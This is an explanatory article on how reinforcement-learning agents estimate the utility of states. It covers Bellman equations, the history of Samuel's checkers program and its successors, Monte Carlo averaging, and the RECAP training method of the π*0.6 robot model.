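# How AI agents learn the utility of states from experience and use it to choose actions

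## States, rewards and expected utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, without being shown the right ones. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new situation. It has to learn from many such experiences which situations are worth reaching. Most methods do this by estimating a utility for each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there onward. If these estimates are good, the agent can use them to choose the action with the best combination of immediate reward and future utility.

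In *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto call the central role of value estimation "arguably the most important thing" learned about the subject in six decades. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still recommends their textbook as the definitive reference, and the textbook's framework has changed little since 2018.

### The agent's loop

At each step, an agent observes its current state and selects an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. Some tasks, such as games, end in a terminal state, after which the agent starts again. Each run from start to terminal state is called an episode. Other tasks, such as controlling a refinery, continue indefinitely.

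Sutton and Barto illustrate the loop with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. They reduce its world to two states, a high battery and a low one. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back to its charger. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the robot runs flat while searching on a low battery, somebody has to rescue it, and the reward is −3. A search that starts on a high battery sometimes leaves the battery high and sometimes low. The transition model contains the probabilities of each possible next state, written P(s′|s,a) and read as "the probability of next state s′ given current state s and action a".

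A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition model, rewards and a discount factor (explained below). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the same five parts for present-day AI agents. "Markov" means that the state and action together must contain all the information about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, not on the world. For example, a robot arm's joint angles alone don't meet the requirement, because an arm at rest and a swinging arm can have the same angles. Angles and velocities together come much closer to meeting it.

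An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. The probability that the agent picks action a in state s is written π(a|s), though many policies simply fix one action per state. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1954) gave the reason for working with such rules, which is that it is enough to know what to do in whatever state one has reached, without choosing the whole sequence of decisions in advance. The classical way to plan is to list every possible sequence and compare the results, which already means more than a million sequences for four actions and ten steps.

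Policies are even more useful when actions have random outcomes. A standard teaching example is a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. The agent starts at the bottom left, in square (1,1). The top right square, (4,3), ends the episode with a reward of +1, and the square beneath it ends the episode with −1. Every other square has a reward of −0.04, a small penalty for taking time. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. An agent that hits a wall stays put. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Oslo, Fjellheim calculates that the plan "up, up, right, right, right" has a probability of only 0.8⁵, about 0.33, of reaching the +1 square. A policy does better because it specifies an action for every square, including those the agent reaches by slipping.

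The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from some moment on. In a task without end this sum can be infinite, so later rewards usually count for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

G₀ is the return from the start, R₁ is the first reward, and R₂ is the second. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The choice of γ can reverse a decision. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent must commit to one of two loops. The first gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the second gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The first loop is better at γ = 0, when only the next reward counts. The second is better at γ = 0.9, and the two are equal at γ = 0.5.

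A return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Nearly every method for learning utilities uses this relation. If γ = 0.5 and the rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, we can work backwards to find each return. The return before the last reward is 2, the one before that is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the earlier ones are 8, 6 and 2.

### Reward and utility

A reward measures a single step. The utility of a state measures everything the agent can expect from that state onward. Burgard, Nebel and De Raedt, in *Acting under Uncertainty*, a set of lectures on AI, write R(s) for the short-term reward and U(s) for the long-term total. Most researchers write V(s) in place of U(s) and speak of a value function; *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that one can equally read such functions as utility functions. The definition, for an agent that follows a fixed policy π,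 is

Uπ(s) = Eπ[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | S₀ = s ]

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The subscript π means that the agent chooses its actions using policy π, and S₀ = s means that it starts in state s. The definition includes the policy because the rewards that follow a state depend on what the agent does there and afterwards.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls for students. The two can differ widely. The can-collecting robot gets no reward on the way to its charger, yet the trip may be the best thing it can do on a low battery. Sutton and Barto use a grid of 25 squares in which one special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom edge, while another gives 5 and moves it to the middle row. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and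 all other moves give 0. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the first square has a utility of 8.8, which is less than its reward because the agent is likely to bump into the edge soon afterwards. The second has a utility of 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best policy, the utilities rise to 24.4 and 19.4, because the agent walks straight back to the first square and collects the reward of 10 every five steps.

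Howard (2002) describes an early practical use of the theory, a study from the days of vacuum-tube computers on which customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company should get a catalogue. The model had about 50 states and a time step of one season. The reward was the marginal profit on a mailing, less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy balanced expected immediate profit against the effect on customers' later states, rather than maximising immediate profit alone. The predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Sears tested the policy on a closely monitored group of customers before adopting it for all of them, and Howard reports that the results strongly confirmed the predictions.

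### The Bellman equations

Because a return splits into the next reward and the rest, so does its average. For a fixed policy this gives the Bellman equation:

Uπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γUπ(s′) ]

Σ means "add up over". The inner sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each term adds R(s,a,s′), the expected reward for that transition, to the discounted utility of s′, then multiplies the total by the probability of reaching s′. The outer sum averages the results over the actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. A state's utility therefore equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected utility of the next state.

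The centre square of Sutton and Barto's 25-square grid provides a check on the equation. Under random movement its utility is 0.7, and its four neighbours have utilities of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. None of the four moves earns a reward, so the right-hand side is 0.9 times the neighbours' average of 0.75, which is 0.675, or 0.7 after rounding. Each state gives one such equation, so a world with n states gives n linear equations in n unknown utilities. These equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

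For the best policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

U\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γU\*(s′) ]

U\*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s, and maxₐ means "take the action that makes the expression after it largest". The equation rests on what Bellman named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) studied a recurrence of this form, prompted by the problem of when to inspect or replace parts of an ageing machine. In that recurrence, the best result with N stages to go is the best available sum of an immediate term and the expected result with N − 1 stages to go.

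The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so ordinary linear algebra no longer solves them, but a solution still exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the standard result that, with finitely many states and actions and with discounting, some policy achieves the highest utility in every state at once, and it need never choose at random. An agent therefore doesn't have to accept lower utility in some states to get the highest utility in others.

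### Choosing by expected utility

An agent that knows the utilities can choose its next action by looking one step ahead. For each action it computes

Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γU(s′) ]

and it takes the action with the highest result. This is a form of the principle of maximum expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from axioms about rational preference.

In the four-by-three grid, with no discounting (γ = 1), the start square has a utility of 0.705 under the best policy, the square above it 0.762 and the square to its right 0.655. If the agent tries to go up, it succeeds with probability 0.8, slips right with probability 0.1, and hits the left wall and stays put with probability 0.1. The expected utility of the next state is 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.1 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.705, or 0.746. The same calculation gives 0.711 for left, 0.700 for down and 0.671 for right, so the agent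 should go up. The start square's reward of −0.04 is the same for all four actions, so it does not affect the comparison. Adding it to 0.746 gives 0.706, which matches the start square's utility of 0.705 up to rounding, as the Bellman equation requires.

An agent that knows the exact utilities U\* needs to look only one step ahead, because U\* already includes the consequences of all later steps. If the agent has only estimates, it may choose badly where the estimates rank two states in the wrong order.

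The action utility Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The advantage is Q(s,a) minus the state's utility U(s) under the same policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it in chess terms as what a move gains over the player's habit.

### What the agent receives and what it has to learn

The reward usually comes from outside the agent. A designer decides what counts as success and the environment supplies the reward, though some systems learn the reward from human judgements. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only the goal itself. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. It is better to put knowledge about which captures tend to help into the program's initial utilities, where experience can correct it.

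Adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes can vary in length. In a task without end, it raises all utilities equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. Burgard and colleagues vary the step reward of −0.04 in the small grid, and the best policy changes with it. At about −1.6 per step or worse, the agent should head for the nearest exit, even the one with a reward of −1. If the step reward is positive, the agent should never finish.

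The agent has to estimate utilities from the rewards it has received, and it often has to learn the transition model as well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a University of Massachusetts lecture, points out that an agent with utilities for states needs this model to predict where its actions lead before it can compare them. An agent with action utilities, which Q-learning estimates directly, can choose the action with the highest utility without a model.

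An agent can seldom solve the Bellman equations exactly, even with a perfect model of its environment. The rules of backgammon and the odds of the dice are known, but the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. An agent therefore usually has to approximate the solution, using whatever experience it has had.

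Turning experience into utilities is not straightforward. Sutton and Barto illustrate the problem with eight recorded episodes from an unknown process with two states, A and B. The example has no actions or discounting.

| Number of episodes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Started in A, moved to B with reward 0, ended with reward 0 |
| 6 | Started in B, ended with reward 1 |
| 1 | Started in B, ended with reward 0 |

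The natural estimate of B's utility is 3/4, because the process visited B eight times and a reward of 1 followed six times. A's utility is harder to estimate, and sound methods give different answers. The only episode that passed through A earned nothing, but it went through B, and most episodes that reach B end with a reward of 1.

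## The first programs that learned to score positions

Board games pose the problem of states A and B on a much larger scale. The only reward, a win or a loss, comes after dozens of moves, and a learning program has to work out what each position along the way was worth. The earliest proposals for game programs avoided this problem by having a person supply the scores.

### A scoring formula written by hand

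Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the fact that every chess position is, with perfect play, a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. A perfect scoring function would therefore need only three values: +1, 0 and −1. Nobody can compute it, because a full analysis from the opening position would have to cover about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon proposed an approximate score instead:

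score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + further terms

Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for three kinds of weak pawn (doubled, backward and isolated), and M for legal moves. If White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. The piece values came from chess players' rules of thumb, and the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses.

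Such a score is misleading in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen is a queen ahead only until the opponent recaptures. Shannon's program would therefore look several moves ahead, score the positions at the end of each line, and work backwards, taking the highest available score on White's turn and the lowest on Black's. This procedure, called minimax, has the same role as averaging over next states in the Bellman equation, but here the next state depends on an opponent who wants a low score rather than on chance.

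Shannon thought the chief weakness of the design was that the machine "will not learn by mistakes". A second program could address this by varying the terms and weights and keeping whichever values won the most games, but Shannon did not find the known methods very practical. Such a program gets one piece of information from each game. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found a way to get information from individual moves.

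### Rote learning

Samuel worked on checkers in his spare time and showed a learning program on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* gave the full description in 1959. The program followed Shannon's basic plan of looking ahead, scoring the final positions with a weighted sum of features, and carrying the scores back by minimax. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and went as far as 20 when captures were pending. It took about 30 seconds a move on an IBM 704.

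Samuel tried two ways of learning. The simpler one, rote learning, stored positions from actual play together with their backed-up scores. If the program always looks three moves ahead, each stored score reflects three moves of analysis. When a search in a later game ends at a stored position, the program uses the stored score in place of the formula, so that line of the search is in effect six moves deep. The program stores the new result too, and another game may extend it to nine. This is an early case of bootstrapping, which is correcting one estimate with another instead of with a final outcome.

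According to the 1959 paper, Samuel stored scores that the search had produced during the game, whatever the game's result. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* says instead that the program recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss, which the paper doesn't support.

Rote learning had an unexpected difficulty with won positions. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so in time the program would have a winning score for every arrangement of the three pieces. Every move would then look equally good, and the program could move its kings around forever without winning. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing the magnitude of the score each time the program carried it back by one move. A win in three moves then scored higher than a win in nine, and a distant loss scored better than a near one. He called this a sense of direction and blamed its absence for the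 failure of several early attempts at learning. A discount factor has much the same effect, though it multiplies the score instead of subtracting from it.

The scoring formula stayed fixed during these tests. Its four terms were piece advantage, denying squares to the opponent, mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement. Samuel had chosen the formula by comparing several formulas with the moves in published games. The program played against itself and against people, including some checkers masters, and followed book games. To save space, it discarded positions it had not used for some time. The memory tape eventually held about 53,000 positions.

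By then the program played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead. Its middle game had hardly improved, because middle-game positions vary so much that the same one rarely comes up twice. Samuel estimated that the program would need to store at least 20 times as many positions to improve noticeably there. He rated it a "rather better-than-average novice".

### Learning by generalization

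The second method adjusted the scoring formula itself instead of storing positions, so what the program learned from one position changed the scores of all positions with similar features. The formula used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up, plus a separate term for piece advantage. Some terms measured familiar ideas such as control of the centre, and others combined two features.

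To learn, the program needed some standard by which to judge its own scores. Samuel's idea was that a score based on looking ahead is usually more reliable than one based on the position alone. At each turn the program saved the formula's score for the current position. At its next turn it searched ahead and compared the backed-up score with the saved one. Samuel called the difference delta:

delta = backed-up score now − score saved at the previous turn

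If the saved score was +4 and the new one was +9, delta was +5, and the earlier score was probably too low. The terms that had contributed positively to it should have had more weight, and those that had contributed negatively should have had less. A negative delta suggested the opposite, although it could also mean that the program had chosen a bad move.

For each term, the program kept a running figure between −1 and +1 that measured how consistently the sign of the term's contribution had matched the sign of delta. It set the weights from these figures, whereas later methods change the weights by an amount proportional to delta. Terms with high figures got large weights, and a term whose figure turned negative had its sign reversed. After every move, the program gave a mark to the term with the lowest figure. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve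 list and replaced it with the term at the top.

For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel intended this drastic step to move Alpha away from a formula that no small change could improve but that was still far from the best.

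### Why one term had to stay fixed

Delta resembles the temporal-difference error of later methods, but it contains no reward. It measures only whether the scores agree with one another, and scores can agree perfectly while having nothing to do with winning. In a footnote, Samuel gave the example of a program that learns to count the squares on the board. That number never changes, so delta would always be zero and the program would make no corrections.

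Samuel's safeguard was the piece-advantage term, which the learning procedure could not alter. It raised a position's score when the program had more pieces than its opponent, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. He described the term as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. In a modern system, the reward defines the task.

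Sutton and Barto doubt that the safeguard was sufficient, because the adjustable weights could in principle settle on values that cancel the fixed term and make the score uninformative again. Samuel thought that zeroing the largest weight in response to black marks freed the program from a local optimum. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may sometimes have freed the program from a formula that was consistent but useless. The 1959 results don't show which happened. Later methods address the problem by including rewards in the correction and giving finished games their true value.

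### What happened in the test games

In the first test, Alpha and Beta played 28 games, starting with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms of equal weight. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes in the most heavily weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 |

The wins and losses are a poor measure of Alpha's strength, because Beta improved whenever it took over Alpha's formula. The opinions of people who played the machine are a better guide. It played extremely poorly in the first seven games. By games 15 to 21 some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel concluded that the procedure learned surprisingly fast but erratically. At least 20 different terms had the largest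 weight at some point.

He traced the instability to several causes. Bad moves by the opponent produced large positive deltas that the earlier position did not justify. New terms entered the formula too often and gained large weights on little evidence. Beta could adopt a poor formula after one lucky win. The program also ignored small deltas, so it credited the position just before a spectacular capture and overlooked the quieter moves that had made the capture possible. An even earlier version had oscillated like an electrical circuit with delayed feedback, because it compared new scores with scores from an outdated formula.

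Samuel made the program respond less to positive deltas, slowed the introduction of new terms and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. When delta was small, the program now kept the earlier position until the difference was large enough to act on. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the results of the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta copied Alpha less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some games, and the starting terms came from the first series. The weights are better evidence of stability than the wins, and they began to settle after 31 or 32 games.

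Rote learning and generalization had nearly opposite strengths. With rote learning, the program played openings like a master and avoided most traps in the endgame, but its middle game was always poor. With generalization, it played weak, unconventional openings and a good middle game, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. According to Samuel, stored positions help most when an action's results are long delayed or a situation needs a special technique, while a general formula helps most when there are very many possible positions and results come soon. He suggested combining the two, but each change in the formula would have made the stored scores out of date.

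### The 1967 sequel and the game against Nealey

A weighted sum can't express that one feature matters only when another is present. Control of the centre, for example, might be worth much more to a player whose back row is secure. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) replaced the sum with signature tables, which developed a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a student at MIT. In the final version, the program sorted 24 features into six groups of four and reduced each feature to three or five possible values. Each group had a table with an entry for every combination of values. The results from these six tables were the inputs to two more tables, and a last table combined the results of those two into the score. Each of six phases of the game had its own set of tables.

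Filling so many entries takes a lot of data, and Samuel no longer relied on self-play to get it. The program went through master games, from a collection of about 250,000 positions, and adjusted the tables to favour the masters' moves. It could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play. After roughly 174,000 moves, the tables' agreement with the masters reached 0.48 on a scale from −1 to +1, which means they scored the master's move above about 74 percent of the alternatives. The old weighted sum had levelled off at 0.26, or about 63 percent of the alternatives. Better features and more data both helped, but both figures measure learning from an expert's examples, so they don't show how much a program can learn from the consequences of its own moves.

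Samuel reported no progress on having the program invent its own features. He wrote that this was still as far off as it had seemed in 1959. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, used a neural network to invent its own features to some extent.

Popular histories usually judge Samuel's program by a single game, its 1962 win against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who checked the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program of the 1990s. Nealey didn't win the Connecticut title until 1966, and his tournament results were never good enough to rank him as a master. The game was even until Nealey's 16th move, which moved the last piece guarding his back row and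 gave the program a king without getting anything in return. The program later made a serious mistake, on a move that Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

The program's win came against a good local player who had blundered. Nealey then played it six more games by post, winning one and drawing five, a score Samuel also gives. Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four of his postal games against it in 1965, though he drew one hurried game over the board. Schaeffer records eight fairly easy wins against it in 1966, four each by Hellman and his challenger Derek Oldbury. These results show that the program, though a better-than-average player, was far below master level, but they don't discredit its learning method.

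### Matchboxes and balancing poles

Samuel's trouble with the spectacular captures was an example of what Marvin Minsky, in a 1961 survey of artificial intelligence, called the credit assignment problem. A game has a single result that depends on many decisions, and the learner has to work out which of them deserve credit or blame.

The simplest way to learn from a game's result is to give every move the same credit or blame. In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British researcher without access to a computer, built a noughts-and-crosses player called MENACE out of about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made the corresponding move. If MENACE won, the operator returned each bead to its box and added three more of the same colour. After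 a draw, the operator returned each bead and added one more, and after a loss, the operator left the drawn beads out. Good moves became more likely over many games, but a blunder in a game that MENACE won also added three beads for that move.

In 1968, Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the idea to a control task. Their program, BOXES, had to push a cart left or right along a short track so that a pole hinged to the cart stayed upright. The only feedback came when the pole fell or the cart ran off the track. The program divided the combinations of position, speed and angle into a couple of hundred "boxes". For each box, it recorded how long runs had lasted after a push to the left and after a push to the right, giving recent runs more weight, and it chose the direction with the better record. BOXES showed that the method could work in a continuous physical system once someone had divided it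 into discrete states.

MENACE and BOXES both attached numbers to actions and had no score for the state itself. They therefore could not measure partway through a run whether the situation had improved or worsened, and could learn only at the end. Samuel's program scored positions and compared successive scores, so it could correct itself during a game.

### Why the work thinned out

Few researchers followed up either approach between the late 1960s and about 1980. Sutton and Barto attribute much of this to a confusion between learning from rewards and learning from correct answers. Many researchers of the 1960s spoke of reward and punishment, but the systems they built learned from a teacher who supplied the right output for each example. Samuel also moved toward learning from a teacher when he switched from self-play to master games, because it was several hundred times faster.

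According to the University of Alberta, publicity around the Nealey game left the false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers turned to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. As late as 1992, an official of Canada's main science funding agency asked Schaeffer whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. Researchers also had no theory to build on. Samuel could make his scores consistent, but he had no equation that defined a correct score. Bellman had such equations, but his methods assumed a complete model of the process, and hardly anyone connected them with learning. It's hard to say how much each of these causes contributed.

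In 1977, Ian Witten published a controller for Markov decision processes, based on work he had first submitted in 1974. After each step, the controller moved its estimate for the previous state slightly towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state. Unlike Samuel's delta, each correction included the reward. Sutton and Barto regard this as the earliest known publication of a temporal-difference learning rule, but it had little influence at the time.

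John Holland reached a similar rule from a different direction. His classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s onward, consist of many if–then rules, each with a number called its strength. Rules that fit the current situation bid a fixed fraction of their strength for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it, and later collects the bid of the rule that acts next. Only the last rule in the chain receives the outside reward. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets to a fire. If the fraction is k, a rule in the middle of a chain changes by

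change in strength = k × (strength of the next rule − its own strength)

Suppose k is 0.1 and the final reward is 10. The last rule's strength settles at 100, where it gives up 10 and receives 10 each time. The rule before it then receives 10 each time and also climbs to 100, and so on back along the chain. Credit reaches the early rules after repeated runs, and no rule needs a record of the whole sequence. However, the strengths are assigned to rules, and one rule may apply in many states.

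### The adaptive critic

Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, at the University of Massachusetts, returned to Michie's balancing pole in 1983. They kept the division into boxes, with 162 of them, and gave the system a reward of −1 when it failed and 0 at all other times. Their new element was a second learner. One part of the system, which later writers call the actor, chose the direction of each push. The other, the adaptive critic, learned a prediction p for each box, which was close to −1 where failure was near and close to 0 where the pole was safe. After each step, the critic calculated

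signal = reward + γ × p(new box) − p(old box)

The same signal corrected the critic's prediction and trained the actor. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a push takes the cart from a box with a prediction of −0.8 to one with −0.2. The reward is 0, but the signal is −0.19 + 0.8 = +0.61, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat that push. A failure has no next box, so its signal is −1 − p(old box). From a box with a prediction of −0.9, the signal is only −0.1, because the critic had already predicted most of the penalty and earlier steps had already received most of it. Each box also kept a fading trace of its recent use, so one signal could adjust several recent pushes.

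In simulation, this system kept the pole up much longer than BOXES did after the same number of failures. The critic turned the rare failure signal into useful feedback at nearly every step. The comparison covers only one task, and the researchers chose the boxes by hand, so it doesn't show that the method would work where nobody knows how to divide up the states.

The system still lacked a theory. Christopher Watkins, then at Philips Research Labs in England, got a reprint of the paper from Sutton at a workshop in 1987 and read it repeatedly. In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins recalls that the algorithm seemed "curiously unrelated to other theory". He found the missing framework in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole decision process was known in advance. Watkins asked what an agent inside the process could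 learn by meeting one state at a time, and realised that reinforcement learning could be understood as dynamic programming carried out step by step from experience. This description fitted the actor and critic as well as a family of other methods, including the Q-learning that Watkins introduced in 1989 and the temporal-difference methods for which Sutton had published a theory in 1988.

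## Averaging the outcomes that follow each state

The simplest way to estimate utilities from a record like the one with states A and B is to apply the definition directly and average, for each state, the returns the agent got after visiting it. This method is commonly called direct utility estimation or Monte Carlo estimation. The second name dates from the 1940s, when physicists at Los Alamos devised games of chance to study processes in the atom bomb.

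The agent follows a fixed policy to the end of an episode, then works backwards to calculate the return from each state it visited. BOXES, a pole-balancing program, did something similar for actions.

Sutton and Barto use blackjack as an example. A state consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11, which makes 200 states. The policy is to keep taking cards until the total is 20 or 21. The only reward comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After 500,000 simulated games, the averages were very close to the true utilities. Hands with such an ace took longest to estimate because they are less common. Solving the Bellman equations would require the exact probability of every result, such as the chance of winning with 14 against each of the dealer's cards. Working these out is tedious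 and error-prone, whereas simulating a game is easy.

### The running average

An agent doesn't have to store all the returns. If N(s) is the number of returns from state s so far, including the latest return G, the agent can update its estimate like this:

U(s) ← U(s) + (1/N(s)) × (G − U(s))

The arrow means "replace the old value with". If the first three returns are 4, 8 and 3, the estimate goes from 4 to 6 to 5, which is the average of the three. A common variant replaces 1/N(s) with a constant step size α. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new return, and old returns gradually lose their influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, recommends this variant for environments that change. It also suits an agent whose policy is changing, because its old returns came from a policy it no longer follows. However, an estimate with a constant step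 size never fully settles.

An episode may visit the same state several times. First-visit averaging counts only the return after the first visit in each episode, while every-visit averaging counts the return after every visit. Suppose an agent stays in one state, gets a reward of 1 at each step, and has a probability of 1/2 of finishing after each step. The true utility is 2. An episode of three steps gives returns of 3, 2 and 1, so the first-visit estimate from that episode is 3 and the every-visit estimate is 2. Across all possible single episodes, first-visit estimates average 2, the true utility, but every-visit estimates average 1.5.

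*The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (2009) attributes this bias to the overlap between returns from the same episode. The bias disappears as episodes accumulate, and both methods converge on the true utility. Every-visit averaging uses more returns and is easier to extend to neural networks. Theorists often prefer first-visit averaging. For example, *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) excludes every-visit updates from its analysis because of the bias.

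The typical error of a first-visit average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of returns, so halving the error takes four times as many visits. In blackjack, where most returns are +1 or −1, the error is roughly 0.1 after 100 visits to a state and 0.01 after 10,000. Long episodes increase the error because each return includes the randomness of every later step. If a return is the sum of 100 independent rewards with equal variance, its variance is 100 times that of a single reward, and the agent needs 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

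### The eight episodes again

For the record of eight episodes, direct estimation gives U(B) = 0.75 and U(A) = 0.

The second figure looks wrong, because A led straight to B and so should also have a utility of 0.75. Both the model-based and the temporal-difference methods of the next two sections give 0.75. Direct estimation doesn't use the link between the two states, so the seven episodes that started in B have no effect on the estimate for A. The single return of 0 is also weak evidence, because a quarter of all visits to A would end with 0 even if its utility were 0.75.

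Sutton and Barto point out that the estimate 0 has the smallest squared error on the recorded returns, but they expect 0.75 to predict future episodes better if the process is Markov. If B instead behaves differently when the process arrives from A, in some way that the state description leaves out, the one return that followed A could be a better guide than the other seven.

### Strengths of direct estimation

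A Monte Carlo estimate of one state's utility doesn't use the estimates for other states, so an error about B can't spread to A. The agent can also estimate the utility of a few states without working out the rest. Sutton and Barto compare this to finding the height of a soap film stretched across a bent wire loop. The usual method adjusts every point on a grid until each is at the average height of its neighbours. To find the height at a single point, one can instead start many random walks there and average the wire's height where each walk reaches it.

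The method also depends less on a complete state description. Suppose a robot's camera can't show whether a coffee grinder is full. The average return after a given image will include cases with full and empty grinders, but it is still the right average for that image as long as the proportion of full grinders stays the same. A method that uses the estimate for the next image can go wrong, because the chance that the grinder is full when that image appears may depend on what came before.

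The main practical drawback of direct estimation is that the agent learns nothing until an episode ends. The method therefore doesn't suit tasks that never end, and it can get stuck if a policy keeps the agent looping through the same states.

### Robots that predict the time to success

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, which learns to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso partly from its own attempts. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". RECAP makes Monte Carlo estimates of utility with a neural network instead of a table.

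Human raters judge each episode on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into one label, success or failure. Every step before the last has a reward of −1. The last step has a reward of 0 if the episode succeeds and a large negative reward if it fails. Rewards are not discounted, so the return from any moment in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The researchers divide returns by the longest episode length for the task to put them between −1 and 0. If the longest episode takes 200 seconds, a moment 50 seconds before success has a return of −0.25.

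A second network, smaller than the policy, learns to predict these returns from the images and the instruction. It divides the range of returns into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual return. This is a form of classification, which a later section compares with predicting a single number. The utility is the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 to −0.2 and 0.2 to −1, the utility is −0.36. Every step of every episode is a training example, so this is a form of every-visit averaging in which the returns that followed similar images are averaged together.

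The system then calculates an advantage for each action in the data:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + utility after those steps − utility now

Suppose the network predicts success in 3,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts success in 2,900. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so the advantage is +50. This calculation uses a second utility estimate, although the utilities are learned from complete returns. During pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the researchers instead use the return to the end of the episode, which is noisier but requires only one prediction per example.

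The policy receives the result as a short text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The researchers set the threshold for each task so that about 40 percent of the robot's new attempts count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they chose about 10 percent, because the robot was already reliable but slow. Actions by a human who takes over to correct the robot always count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, given these labels. When the robot is working, the policy receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

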